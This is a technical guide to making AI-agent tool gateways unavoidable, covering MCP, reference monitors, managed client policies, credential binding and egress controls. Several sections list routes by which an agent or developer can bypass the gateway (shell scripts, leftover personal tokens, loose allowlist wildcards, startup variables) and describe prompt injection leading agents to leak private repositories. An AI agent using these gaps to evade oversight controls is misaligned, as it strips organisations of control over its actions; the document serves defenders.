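# Making agent tool gateways unavoidable with managed client policy and egress lockdown

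## What a tool gateway is and what it takes for every call to pass through it

A tool gateway is a proxy between AI agents and the outside tools they use. An AI agent here is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and software carries it out, such as reading a bug report, querying a database or posting a message. The gateway gives an organisation one place to identify the caller, decide whether to allow the call, and record it.

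A tool gateway can act only on the calls that reach it. A developer can often bypass it by connecting an agent directly to a new tool with one command, and an agent that runs shell commands can reach many services without a tool connection. Organisations that want to rely on the gateway therefore enforce settings in the agent software and restrict network traffic to block these other routes.

Most of this happens around the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for agents to list and call tools. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, started it in late 2024. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now governs it and has over 140 member organisations, according to the software company Red Hat. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement.

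### How an agent calls a tool

MCP connects a client to a tool server. The client is the coding agent, editor or desktop app that runs the model's tool calls, such as Claude Code or Visual Studio Code. (The MCP documentation calls this application the "host" and uses "client" only for the component inside it that holds each connection.) A tool server is a program that offers tools over MCP.

Tool servers are either local or remote, and the difference matters for control. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* uses a server that gives an agent access to the filesystem as its example of a local server. It runs as a process on the user's machine and exchanges messages with the client over standard input and output, the channels that programs on one computer use to pass text to each other. Network equipment can't observe those messages, although the local server may itself contact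 an outside service. A remote server, such as the one run by the error-monitoring service Sentry, takes requests over HTTP and typically serves many clients.

An exchange begins when the client sends the request `tools/list`. The server replies with a catalogue that gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema for the inputs it accepts. The client merges the catalogues from all its servers and shows the result to the model. When the model picks a tool, it produces the tool's name and a set of arguments, which the client sends to the right server as a `tools/call` request. The server does the work and returns a result, and the client passes that back to the model, which reads it and carries on. A remote call to open a support ticket has roughly this form, minus the version and client details that every request also carries:

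```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_ticket

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "create_ticket",
            "arguments": {"title": "Login page fails on mobile"}}}
```

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, in *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own, based on the context and the user's prompt. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call. Guidance from the US National Security Agency, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), points out that authorisation and tying a session to an identity are also optional. It cites the protocol's own documentation, which acknowledges that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level. MCP does not require clients to go through a proxy, so any such requirement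 has to come from outside the protocol.

### Where the gateway sits and what it can check

A tool gateway sits between a client and the tool servers, acting as a server to the client and as a client to the tool servers. It presents the approved tools as a single server, and every listing, call and result that uses this server passes through the gateway.

Red Hat's gateway, a technology preview, has the usual functions. A caller without a valid token from the company's identity system gets an error instead of a list of tools. Administrators can restrict who may use which server or tool, and how often. Within Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform, they can also filter the tools by identity, require approval for sensitive calls and log every tool execution.

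Some of this filtering happens when the client requests the tool catalogue. The specification allows a server to return only the tools the caller is permitted to use, which keeps the others out of the model's context. Hiding a tool doesn't block calls to it, so permissions must also be checked on each `tools/call` request. Clients may cache a catalogue for as long as the server permits (five minutes in the specification's example), so a tool can stay on the list after an administrator has withdrawn it. A program that has the tool's name can also send a call without consulting any list.

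The July 2026 version of MCP made that check easier. Under the previous version, a client calling a remote server first opened a session, and later requests depended on it. Each request is now independent and carries its method and tool name in HTTP headers, as in the example above, so a gateway can authorise a call without opening the body. Servers reject requests whose headers and body disagree, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) notes on the release candidate. A caller therefore cannot label a forbidden call as a permitted one, provided the server behind the gateway follows this rule. The arguments mostly stay in the body, so a gateway still has to read it to check what a call would do as well as which tool it names.

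*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) presents a research gateway, the Agentic Reference Monitor, that blocks any text argument longer than 10,000 characters, any file path that points to stored keys or passwords, and any argument that matches the pattern of a known credential. It also blocks calls to a tool that the agent has already called 100 times in a session or whose input schema has changed since its first use. Results come back through the same gateway, which records where each piece of data came from and can use that record to check later calls.

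A gateway does not observe everything that a call triggers. If an approved tool runs a script, the gateway can at most read the script's text, and it cannot observe the files and connections the script opens. For this reason, the system in *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks the system calls that a tool makes while it runs, which are the requests a program sends to the operating system to open a file or a connection. It can block a harmful call while the rest of the task continues. Gateways also have their own faults. In May 2026 the NSA judged security proxies that interpret MCP traffic to be limited and still maturing, and advised caution in using them with sensitive data.

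### The reference monitor and complete mediation

Computer security has had a standard for unavoidable checks since the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but the usual defence of keeping outsiders away from the machine didn't protect against someone who already had an account. A panel under contract to the Air Force considered the threat of a malicious user with legitimate access who can write and run programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes the panel's answer, the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that implements a reference monitor.

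- It "must be tamper proof".
- It "must always be invoked".
- It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", and it must be possible to assure that those tests are complete.

Anderson drew a conclusion from the second requirement that bears directly on AI agents. If some programs are exempt from the check, they become part of the security mechanism, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. Anderson's example was the HIS 635, a mainframe of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write to a device, however, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the machine did not always apply its otherwise sound check. The operating system could not serve as the trusted mechanism either, because with its supporting software it ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions,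 too many to verify.

A coding agent that sends its MCP calls to a gateway but runs its shell commands directly has the same structure. So does a client that enforces a company's rule about which servers it may contact, because the rule holds only as long as the client applies it. By Anderson's reasoning, the client is then part of the security mechanism. Such clients are large programs that change often, and many run under the account of the user they are supposed to restrict.

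In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder turned the second requirement into a general design principle, which they named complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle covers initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. To follow it during a gateway outage, clients must fail closed, meaning they stop, rather than fail open by carrying on without the gateway.

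Complete mediation also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. The client name in an MCP request is not enough, because the client fills it in itself and the field is meant for debugging and compatibility, so the gateway has to require a credential. A valid credential identifies the user's account, but does not by itself show whether the person or the agent chose the action.

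Chinaei claims all three of Anderson's properties for the Agentic Reference Monitor. Two of the claims rest on how the software is built. It runs in a separate process that the agent cannot modify, and its enforcement code is about 910 lines long. The third claim, complete mediation, assumes that the monitor is the sole proxy between the client and the tool servers and that the agent has no other path to the outside world. The proxy's code cannot guarantee this, so someone has to arrange it on the laptops, networks and accounts where the agents work.

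Complete mediation holds if every route by which an agent's action can reach an outside service either passes through the gateway or is blocked. Showing that every route is covered is difficult. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because one must show that one has anticipated every possible threat. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system for agents with a tool gateway in its kernel. Its author first claimed "123 paths, 100% mediated" but later withdrew the claim. Mediation was complete for MCP tools and for the functions that the system offers to agents, but six paths through lower-level system calls had no gate. One person controlled that whole operating system, and listing every route is harder for a company that buys its clients, laptops and cloud services from different vendors.

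### Six routes to an outside service

For an organisation with ordinary coding agents and editors, the routes around a gateway fall into six kinds.

1. A user adds a remote tool server directly to the client, which then sends calls to that server and not to the gateway.
2. A local tool server on the user's machine takes calls from the client and contacts outside services itself.
3. The agent runs a shell command or a script that calls a service's API, the interface through which other programs use the service.
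4. A tool built into the client, or one that arrives with a plugin, reaches the outside service.
5. A connector run by the AI provider links the user's account with a service and makes the call from the provider's side.
6. The user turns to another client, or to a device that the organisation does not manage.

Most of these take little effort. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives a single command that adds a remote server from its web address or a local one from the command that launches it. A software project's files can also define servers, which Claude Code doesn't use until the user approves them. The documentation also lists servers that come inside plugins, built-in servers for controlling a browser or the whole computer, and connectors that Claude Code fetches from the user's claude.ai account. An administrator who checks only the servers that users have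 typed in would miss these last three kinds.

Shell commands do not involve MCP. A script that calls a service's API sends no `tools/list` or `tools/call`, so a rule about tool servers doesn't apply to it. Provider-run connectors are especially awkward for a network team because the provider's systems make the call, and the company's network carries only the traffic between the client and the provider. Tool servers are also not tied to one client. Anthropic's documentation explains how to convert setup instructions written for Claude Desktop or Cursor, a rival code editor, into a form that Claude Code accepts. The conversion can also run the other way, so a rule in one client doesn't restrict another client installed alongside it.

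### Four parties the gateway may have to hold against

Whether a blocked route stays blocked depends on who is trying to use it. The mildest case is a developer who adds a tool without ill intent, perhaps without having heard of the gateway. A default setting and a clear error message may be enough to stop this developer. Saltzer and Schroeder called controls of this strength "mistake-prevention features". They accepted that such features can make any breach likely to be deliberate, but thought it wrong to claim that the features provide security.

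A developer who wants to bypass the rule but lacks administrator rights is harder to stop. They can edit any file in their own account, run programs of their choice and read the client's documentation, but they cannot change protected system files or remove the device management software. A policy stored in the user's own settings file will not stop them, but one that the operating system protects may.

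A developer with administrator rights or an unmanaged device can remove or replace anything the organisation has installed on the machine. Controls on the device can delay the developer and may leave a trace, but any control meant to stop them has to be in the network or in the service they are trying to reach.

The last party is the agent itself. It may be mistaken, or it may be following instructions that an attacker planted in a web page, an email or a tool's output, an attack called prompt injection. Either way, it acts with the user's privileges, which are often broad. The NSA describes how users gave the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting service, blanket access to act on their behalf, which let compromised tools read private repositories and publish the contents in public ones. If the user is an administrator, the agent's commands may also run with administrator rights. Chinaei's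 central point is that an agent observes when the gateway denies a call, and the denial can affect what the agent does next.

Published guarantees tend to cover only part of this range. Chinaei assumes an attacker who controls content that the agent reads but cannot alter the agent's code or the monitor, and treats malicious users as out of scope. Anderson's panel started from the malicious user. A company faces both kinds of attacker, and its controls may give complete mediation against one but only make bypass harder for the other.

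Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "work factor" for comparing the effort of getting round a mechanism with the attacker's resources. In their example, a four-letter password has 456,976 possibilities, which may be adequate against a person typing guesses at a terminal but is a minor barrier to a computer that tries a million a second. They warned that the measure applies only imperfectly to computer systems, because people usually defeat a mechanism by finding a flaw, and nobody can reliably predict how long that will take. Likewise, an obstacle that deters people because it is tedious should be much less effective against an agent that can try one command after another.

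### Which control is meant to close which route

Client policy, meaning settings that an administrator imposes on a client over the user's own, is meant to stop users from adding remote and local tool servers. It is usually an allowlist that names the gateway as the only permitted server. This follows the principle Saltzer and Schroeder called fail-safe defaults, which is to refuse anything not explicitly permitted. Where the client offers the settings, the same policy is meant to switch off built-in tools, plugins and provider-run connectors. To control shell commands and scripts, the organisation needs to confine the processes that the agent starts. The NSA likewise recommends running tools in sandboxes that restrict their access to files and networks. Restrictions on egress, the traffic that leaves a machine or a company network, are meant to catch direct connections that the client policy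 and the sandbox have missed, including those from a second client on the same network. For unmanaged devices, the main control is possession of the credentials. If only the gateway holds them, a direct call fails wherever it comes from. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) applies this idea to cloud infrastructure, where every path that can change something accepts only the broker's credentials. This control works for services whose access rules the organisation sets, but not for an outside service where the user can open a personal account.

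## Set up the gateway as one server that alone holds the credentials

The organisation has to set up the gateway first because every later control refers to it. For example, a client policy has to allow the gateway's address, and an outside service has to accept its identity. The organisation puts its approved tools behind the single server that the gateway presents, called an aggregated server. It then arranges for the services those tools use to refuse calls from anywhere but the gateway.

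### How a request passes through an aggregated server

Cloudflare, in *MCP server portals*, describes the sequence for a gateway that it hosts on its own network.

1. The client connects to the gateway's address. It has no token yet, so the gateway refuses the request and tells it where to sign in.
2. The user signs in through a browser with the company's identity provider, the system that manages staff accounts.
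3. The gateway confirms who the user is and returns a single list of tools, merged from the servers that this user may reach.
4. The model picks a tool, and the client sends the call to the same address. The gateway works out from the tool's name which server offers it, attaches a credential for that server and forwards the call.
5. The server does the work, and its response returns by the same path.

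The fourth step requires every name on the merged list to be unique. Cloudflare puts the server's identifier in front of each tool's name, so `list_issues` on a server called `github` becomes `github_list_issues`. It routes a call by splitting the name at the first underscore, so a server's identifier cannot contain one. The open-source gateway agentgateway, which the Agentic AI Foundation hosts, also adds prefixes by default when it has more than one server behind it. For applications that need the plain names, agentgateway's *Virtual MCP* documents a setting that turns the prefixes off. With that setting, the gateway will not start if two servers have a tool with the same name.

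The merged list comes from a stored copy of each server's catalogue. For servers that let the gateway register itself automatically, Cloudflare refreshes the copy about every two hours and enables any new tool it finds by default. If the provider of an approved server adds a tool for deleting projects, every user of that server could have it within hours without anyone at the company deciding to allow it. Administrators can change the default so that only the tools they name are available. Envoy AI Gateway's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Gateway* describes the same default in another open-source product, which exposes all of a server's tools unless the configuration selects some. An organisation that wants fail-safe defaults therefore has to set them itself in both products.

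Aggregation also turns some local faults into shared ones. Cloudflare uses an administrator's token to fetch each server's catalogue. When that token expires, the server disappears from the portal for all users, and Cloudflare does not notify the administrators. In agentgateway's example, one local server that fails to start prevents clients from connecting to any server in the set. Such outages matter for enforcement because they give developers a reason to look for another route to the approved tools they have lost.

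### Forty tools reduced to eleven

Suppose a company puts three servers behind a Cloudflare portal. The `code` server gives access to source code through 18 tools, `errors` collects error reports and has 12 tools, and `crm` holds customer records and has 10. The administrator hides all tools by default, then enables the 16 that staff need. An access policy limits `crm` to the sales team. A developer who is not in sales can use 11 of the 40 tools.

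| Server | Tools on the server | Tools the administrator enables | Tools the developer can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `code` | 18 | 7 | 7 |
| `errors` | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| `crm` | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 16 | 11 |

The developer's client lists 14 tools, because Cloudflare adds three of its own for listing the servers and switching them on or off. A user can switch off a server to shorten the list, but cannot use these tools to reach anything the portal's policy doesn't allow.

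Both `code` and `errors` happen to offer a tool called `search_issues`. When the developer asks the agent to find reports of failed logins, the model picks `errors_search_issues`. Reduced to the lines that matter, the call travels as two separate requests:

```
Client to gateway
  POST https://tools.example.com/mcp
  Authorization: Bearer TOKEN_FOR_GATEWAY
  Mcp-Name: errors_search_issues

Gateway to error-reporting server
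  POST https://errors.example.net/mcp
  Authorization: Bearer TOKEN_FOR_ERROR_SERVER
  Mcp-Name: search_issues
```

The client never receives the second token. Cloudflare hides the eight `errors` tools that the administrator left off and blocks any call a script sends to them.

In this design, the per-user rule applies to a whole server and the choice of tools applies to a whole portal, so two teams that need different tools from `code` would each need their own portal. Red Hat (2025) describes how its gateway removes individual tools from the list according to the user's permissions. The gateway reads those permissions from a cryptographically signed header, so the client can't widen them by editing the request.

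An agent with a short list of tools can still have broad access. Cloudflare runs a tool server for managing its own products, and SecureAuth's *Cloudflare* explains that one of that server's tools, `execute`, can call every endpoint in the company's API, from domain records to security settings. An administrator who enables only `execute` therefore barely limits what the agent can do. For tools like this, the administrator has to limit access through the permissions of the credential that the gateway attaches. The example in Envoy AI Gateway's documentation narrows access by connecting to a read-only address for GitHub issues, keeping only the tools whose names contain "issue", and taking the GitHub token from a secret stored on the gateway's side.

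A gateway can also check a call against the wrong route's permissions. Guan reports in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (2026) that before version 1.4.0, agentgateway could check a call against one route's permissions but send it over an existing connection to a server on another route, even if that other route denied all traffic. Version 1.4.0 rejects such mismatches, and they can't arise in the July 2026 version of MCP because it has no reusable sessions.

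The change to MCP does not help with rules that examine a call's contents. Gateways limit how much of a request they hold in memory, and older versions of agentgateway applied these rules to only the first part of an oversized request but forwarded all of it. Since version 1.4.0, a rule that needs the whole request fails to evaluate when the request is too large. Guan points out that a "deny" rule that fails to evaluate still lets the call through, so agentgateway's documentation recommends writing such rules as conditions that a call must satisfy. An administrator who moves existing rules to a new gateway should check whether each one allows or blocks the call when it fails to evaluate.

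### Where the gateway runs and which servers it can reach

Where a product runs affects which servers it can reach and who can tamper with it. Cloudflare hosts its portals, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, hosts its gateway. *Core concepts for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* describes how the AWS gateway merges remote tool servers into one virtual server and can turn a company's existing web APIs and cloud functions into tools. Red Hat builds its gateway for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across a cluster of machines, and for OpenShift, Red Hat's own version of Kubernetes. An organisation can install agentgateway on a single machine or in a Kubernetes cluster.

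| Gateway | Where it runs | Local tool servers | How it authenticates callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Cloudflare's network | Not directly; the organisation must first host them behind an HTTP address | Company sign-in through a browser, or a service token for automated jobs |
| AWS | Amazon's cloud | Not directly; it connects to remote servers, APIs and functions | Signed tokens from an identity provider, or AWS's own request signatures; administrators can turn authentication off for development |
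| Red Hat | The organisation's Kubernetes or OpenShift cluster | Each server needs an HTTP route | Signed tokens from an identity system, which is Keycloak in Red Hat's example |
| agentgateway | A machine or cluster that the organisation chooses | Yes; it starts them as its own subprocesses | Signed tokens, once the organisation configures them |

A gateway on a central machine cannot replace every local server. If it starts a server that reads files, that server reads the central machine's files, not those on the developer's laptop. Tools that only need a network connection, such as one that queries GitHub, work well on the central machine. Tools that need the user's own files or browser have to stay on the laptop, either as approved exceptions or behind a gateway that runs there too.

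Docker's MCP Gateway is an example of the second arrangement. Traefik's *Best MCP Gateways 2026* (2026), a comparison by a company that sells a competing gateway, describes Docker's open-source version as a local developer tool that runs each tool server in an isolated container. It does not authenticate incoming callers. Docker sells central policy as a separate, invitation-only product, and if that policy is not active for a user, the gateway fails open and permits that user's calls.

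Credentials are less safe in a gateway that runs on the laptop. The gateway needs its secrets on that machine, where a developer with administrator rights, or an agent in the same account, may be able to read them. A central gateway keeps its secrets on machines that neither the developer nor the agent controls, so an organisation that uses a local gateway for files and browsers may still want a central one for services that hold company data.

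### What one address gives the client policy and what it hides

With an aggregated server, the client policy needs only one entry. Otherwise, the administrator would have to list every approved server in every client and update all those lists whenever a team adopted a new tool. JFrog, which sells software for managing code packages, describes this approach in *Enforce MCP Usage in Claude Code with Managed Settings*. The company generates a Claude Code policy that permits a single server. The entry identifies a command rather than a web address because JFrog's proxy, Agent Guard, starts on the user's machine. Administrators approve individual servers in JFrog's catalogue, and the entry in Claude Code stays the same.

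The disadvantage is that the client can't detect when the servers behind the address change. agentgateway (2026) describes a setup in which an administrator adds a server by labeling it in Kubernetes, without changing the gateway's configuration. A company that wrote about its use of agentgateway for the Agentic AI Foundation similarly valued being able to put several internal servers behind one interface through configuration alone, without changing code or redeploying. In both cases the client still connects to the server it approved earlier, so a prompt that asks the user to approve each new server won't appear, though the client may detect that the list of tools has grown.

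Aggregation therefore moves the decision about which servers to trust from the user and the client to whoever can change the gateway. In the Kubernetes setup, that could include anyone with permission to label a service in the part of the cluster that the gateway watches. The organisation should give that permission to few people and record each change, as it would for a firewall rule. It also has to compare the gateway's current tools with the approved list periodically, because the client policy will look correct whatever the gateway exposes.

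Some gateways also hide individual tools from the client. Large catalogues take up space in the model's context, so Cloudflare offers a setting called Code Mode that replaces all the tools with one that searches the catalogue and another that runs short programs to call the tools. The developer in the example would then see a general tool for running code instead of `errors_search_issues` and the rest. Client rules that ask for approval before a particular tool would no longer match, nor would network filters that read the tool's name from the request header. By default, Cloudflare lets each client choose Code Mode through the address it uses to connect. An administrator who relies on per-tool rules in the client should turn Code Mode off.

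### Tokens that work for only one recipient

Client policy does not cover scripts that call a service's API, but a service that requires a credential will refuse any script without one it accepts. For this protection to hold, the token a client uses at the gateway must not also work at the service.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the MCP specification, requires a client to name the server it wants to use when it requests a token. The authorisation server, which issues tokens, can then bind the token to that server. A tool server must reject any token not meant for it. In the example, the error-reporting server must reject `TOKEN_FOR_GATEWAY`, even if the developer copies it out of the client and sends it there by hand.

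The specification also forbids a tool server from passing on the token it received from the client. If the server needs to call another service, it must use a separate token issued by that service's own authorisation server. The rule is meant to keep a token from working across services, but it also makes the gateway harder to bypass. If the gateway passed tokens through, the client would hold a token that the service accepts, and the user could call the service directly with it.

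These rules have gaps. The binding works only if the authorisation server supports it, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) defines its optional authorisation process only for HTTP connections. A local server instead takes its credentials from its environment, usually from settings on the user's machine, where any program in the same account may be able to read them. Moving the server behind a central gateway also moves the credentials off that machine.

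Some gateways can also pass tokens through. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime targets* lists token passthrough as one of four options for a connection type that forwards requests without merging tools. According to Traefik, Kong, another gateway vendor, does not forward tokens by default but lets administrators turn forwarding on. An organisation that uses either option needs another way to make the service refuse direct calls.

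### Whose credential the gateway uses

Zuplo, an API gateway vendor, documents three ways for a gateway to obtain the second token: each user signs in to the service separately, all users share one authorisation, or the gateway exchanges a token from the company's identity system for one that the service accepts. Cloudflare's portals support the first two and use separate sign-in by default.

Separate sign-in keeps the service's own permissions in force. If the developer may read only two code repositories, calls through the gateway can read only those two, and the service's log shows the developer's name. But it does not make the gateway the only holder of a valid credential, because the developer can sign in to the service again from a different client, which then receives its own token. The service accepts both tokens unless it restricts which applications may connect.

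With a shared credential, developers don't need their own accounts at the service, so they may have no way to sign in outside the gateway. But everyone who uses the gateway acts with the same permissions. With Cloudflare, these are the permissions of the account the administrator used to set up the connection. The service's log shows that account for every call, so only the gateway's log can connect a call to a person. The administrator can sign in with any account when adding a server, so an organisation that chooses this option should create an account with few permissions for the purpose.

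### Services that accept only the gateway

The stronger arrangement is for the service itself to check that a request came from the gateway, as AWS recommends in *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*. AgentCore Runtime, AWS's service for hosting agents and tool servers, supports two versions of the check, depending on how callers authenticate.

If callers use AWS's identity system, the administrator attaches a policy to the hosted service that accepts requests only from the gateway's role, an identity that software can take on to receive temporary credentials. If callers use tokens from another identity provider, the administrator lists the gateway as the only permitted workload. AWS explains that the gateway marks the source of every request it forwards, and the service checks that mark on arrival. In either case, the service refuses requests that a developer sends to it directly,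 even with a valid personal sign-in.

With this check, an organisation can hold individuals accountable and still route every request through one gateway. AWS describes this setup for its service that stores agents' memories. The gateway forwards each caller's identity, and the service applies that person's permissions. The organisation can also require that the request came through the gateway, so that developers have their own permissions but can use them only that way.

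The gateway's role needs protection, because any software that can take it on can make the same calls. AWS recommends naming the exact resources that may use a role. It also warns that any code inside one of its hosted agent environments can obtain the credentials of that environment's role. An agent that runs there must therefore have a separate role that the services do not accept. If it shared the gateway's role, it could call the services directly.

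AWS's own services can make these checks because they all support its identity system. Classmethod's *[Update] IAM authentication is now available for MCP Server targets* notes that the gateway can prove its AWS identity only to services that can verify AWS's signatures. A tool server that a company runs on an ordinary AWS virtual machine can't verify them, so the gateway needs a different credential for it, such as an OAuth token issued to the gateway alone.

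Cloudflare warns of the same gap in its own product. Users whom an administrator has blocked from a server in the portal can still connect at the server's direct address. For servers that a company runs itself, Cloudflare's documented remedy is to make the server use the company's sign-in, which blocked users fail wherever they connect. Permitted users could presumably still sign in at the direct address, bypassing the portal's tool selection and log. To close that route as well, the company needs to restrict where requests may come from.

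### Source addresses and private connections

Many outside services cannot recognise a gateway's identity but can restrict access by network address. Cloudflare can send portal traffic through its filtering service, also called Gateway, so that calls reach the tool server from addresses reserved for the customer. The company then asks the service to accept requests for its account only from those addresses. A token copied to a home computer won't work there because the request comes from a different address.

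An address identifies a network, not a program, so if ordinary web traffic from staff laptops uses the same addresses, the service cannot distinguish a laptop's direct call from one made by the portal. The restriction singles out the gateway only if the organisation reserves an address for it and sends all other traffic through another. Administrators also have to turn on this routing for each server, since it is off by default.

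A company can use a private connection to avoid exposing its own tool server to the internet. Cloudflare's portal can reach a server on a private network through an outbound tunnel, although the systems that issue its tokens must still be reachable from the internet. AWS offers private connections between a customer's network and AWS services, and describes policies on the hosted service that require requests to come from a particular private network.

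A private network that includes staff laptops has the same weakness as a shared address, because the laptops can reach the server too, so the company has to place the server where only the gateway can connect to it. The policy on an AWS private connection can select callers by AWS identity but not by the user named in an OAuth token. For callers who authenticate through an outside identity provider, the administrator therefore has to let everyone through the connection and rely on the service's own check.

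These restrictions work best for services that the company hosts. For an outside service, the company can use only the restrictions that the provider offers, and some may be limited to certain plans. According to Cloudflare, some tool servers also reject requests from proxies like its own. The company then has to allow a direct connection, use a different gateway or do without the tool.

### Where a direct call still succeeds

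Personal access tokens are the most common weakness. Many services let users create long-lived tokens for their own scripts, and Red Hat lists such tokens and API keys among the authentication methods that tool servers use. A developer may have created one years before the company installed its gateway and left it in a settings file. The agent can use that token in a shell command, and the request will look like an ordinary one from a valid user. AWS advises assuming that an agent can do anything its tokens, keys and permissions allow.

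The service's administrator can revoke existing tokens and, where the service allows it, stop users from creating new ones or limit the addresses from which tokens work. Revoking old tokens matters as much as banning new ones, because moving a connection behind the gateway gives the gateway a new credential but doesn't revoke the old one. Some developers will have good reasons to use a personal token, such as a build script that no tool server can replace, but the gateway doesn't check requests made with these tokens.

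Services that let anyone open an account and issue a key are harder to control, because the company does not administer users' personal accounts. A key from a personal account does not give access to the company's records at the service, but an agent can use it to send company data there, for example by uploading a file to a personal storage account. Keeping the company's credential only in the gateway does not prevent this.

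Public services need no credential. For example, InfoQ (2026) reports that agents can now use AWS's own tool server to search its documentation without an AWS account. Gateways can also connect to public servers, and AWS's gateway lets an administrator connect to one with no authorisation. The results from a public server may be harmless to share, but the search text can contain anything the agent has read, including source code or customer details. Because there is no credential to withhold or account to restrict, the company can block direct calls to a public service only on the user's machine or on the network.

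## Write the client rule that admits only the gateway

Once the gateway is running, an administrator writes a rule for each client that permits the gateway's address and refuses other tool servers. Before loading a server, the client checks the server's configuration against the rule, but it doesn't examine the server's code or traffic. A small difference in how an administrator writes an entry can therefore admit a server that nobody meant to approve, and two clients can interpret the same entry differently.

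### A fixed set or an allowlist

Claude Code supports two designs, according to Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*. In the first, the administrator installs a file called `managed-mcp.json` in a protected system folder, and Claude Code ignores the servers that users have configured. A file that supplies only the gateway is short:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "gateway": {
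      "type": "http",
      "url": "https://mcp-gateway.example.com/mcp"
    }
  }
}
```

Users can't add other servers or change this one. The file also excludes servers that come with plugins and the claude.ai connectors that Claude Code fetches automatically. On a workstation, Claude Code exits at startup if the user names extra servers on the command line. Anthropic explains that in terminal sessions the file also blocks Claude in Chrome, the built-in server that controls a browser. Administrators can turn the connectors or the browser server back on with separate settings.

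Users have very little choice under this design. They sign in to the gateway with their own accounts, which is safer than putting a shared key in a file that anyone on the machine can read. They can also block the gateway for themselves, because Claude Code applies each user's own denylist of forbidden servers to the servers in the file.

The second design is an allowlist, `allowedMcpServers`, which lists the servers that Claude Code may load. A user, a plugin or the organisation still has to add each server. By default, Claude Code merges the administrator's allowlist with any list in the user's settings, so users can broaden it. Setting `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` to true makes Claude Code ignore every allowlist except the administrator's. The similarly named `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` locks a different group of rules and does not affect the allowlist.

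With a locked allowlist, users still decide whether to add the gateway and what to call it. A user who never adds it has none of its tools, but can't add another server instead. Administrators can use `managedMcpServers`, which requires version 2.1.259 or later, to supply remote servers to everyone so that users don't have to add the gateway themselves. Users can turn off a supplied server but can't edit or remove it. `managedMcpServers` restricts nothing by itself, because users keep the servers they already have.

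Together, these settings can come close to the fixed set. The administrator supplies the gateway, locks the allowlist and leaves it empty. An empty allowlist permits only the servers the organisation supplies, so the gateway loads and any server a user adds is blocked. The list must be present, because Claude Code permits every server if it is missing. An administrator can deliver all three settings through Anthropic's service, whereas `managed-mcp.json` has to be a file on the machine.

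If an organisation can install files on every machine, the fixed set is the stricter choice because it also blocks Claude in Chrome, which an allowlist leaves available. The file can also include approved local servers, such as those for the user's own files. An allowlist is more convenient where teams choose different servers from an approved catalogue.

### Names, addresses and commands

An allowlist entry in Claude Code identifies a server by its name, its URL or the command that starts it.

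Users choose a server's name when they add it, so they can call any server `github`. Anthropic warns that a name entry "is not a security control". GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* makes the same point about GitHub Copilot, the company's coding assistant, and describes name matching as a convenience.

Claude Code limits which servers a name entry can admit. Once an allowlist contains any URL entry, a remote server must match a URL, and once it contains any command entry, a local server must match a command. Each condition applies only to its own type of server, which an administrator who mixes entries can miss. If the list contains only the name `github` and one approved command, a local server called `github` won't load unless its command matches, but a remote server called `github` will load from any address because the list has no URL entry. A gateway rule should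 therefore contain the gateway's URL and no names.

URL entries accept `*` as a wildcard. Claude Code ignores case in the hostname but not in the path, and an entry without a path covers every path on that host. An entry with a full hostname and no port covers only the standard port, 443 for HTTPS, but an entry with a wildcard in the hostname covers every port. An entry for `https://*.example.com/*` would therefore admit any port on any host under that domain, which might include a developer's test server.

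If the gateway runs on the user's laptop, the pattern `http://localhost:*/*` is too broad. It covers every port, so it would admit any tool server the user starts there over HTTP. Naming a single port is better, although the rule still can't check which program is listening on it.

The port rule makes an allowlist stricter but a denylist weaker. An entry that denies `https://staging.example.com/*` does not block a server on port 8443 of the same host, so Anthropic recommends a pattern that covers every port. Claude Code also matches denied commands exactly, so a slight change to a command avoids the block. A denylist is useful for removing a known server from an otherwise permitted group, but it can't restrict users to a single gateway.

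Entries can also contain environment variables, named values that a program receives when it starts. Since version 2.1.219, variables set in a project's or user's settings file can't change the meaning of an allowlist entry. Variables from the shell that launched Claude Code still can, so Anthropic advises administrators to write URLs and commands literally.

### What a command match leaves unchecked

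For a local server, Claude Code compares only the text of the command and its arguments, which must all match in order. An entry for `npx -y server` doesn't match `npx server`, or `npx -y server` with an extra option at the end.

A rule that matches a server's command doesn't cover the environment variables that the user's configuration passes to the program. In Anthropic's example, `node server.js` matches regardless of its variables, but some variables change what Node.js, the program that runs the script, loads at startup. An approved command can therefore run code that the administrator never saw. To control the variables as well, the administrator has to define the server in `managed-mcp.json`.

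The comparison also doesn't cover the program's contents. *Restrict MCP servers from requirements.toml*, a January 2026 proposal by OpenAI developer gt-oai to add an allowlist to the company's coding agent, Codex, notes that someone could still replace the program at an approved path with a malicious one. Codex could check a hash, a fingerprint of the file's contents, but gt-oai pointed out that this would break updates and considered the wider problem out of scope.

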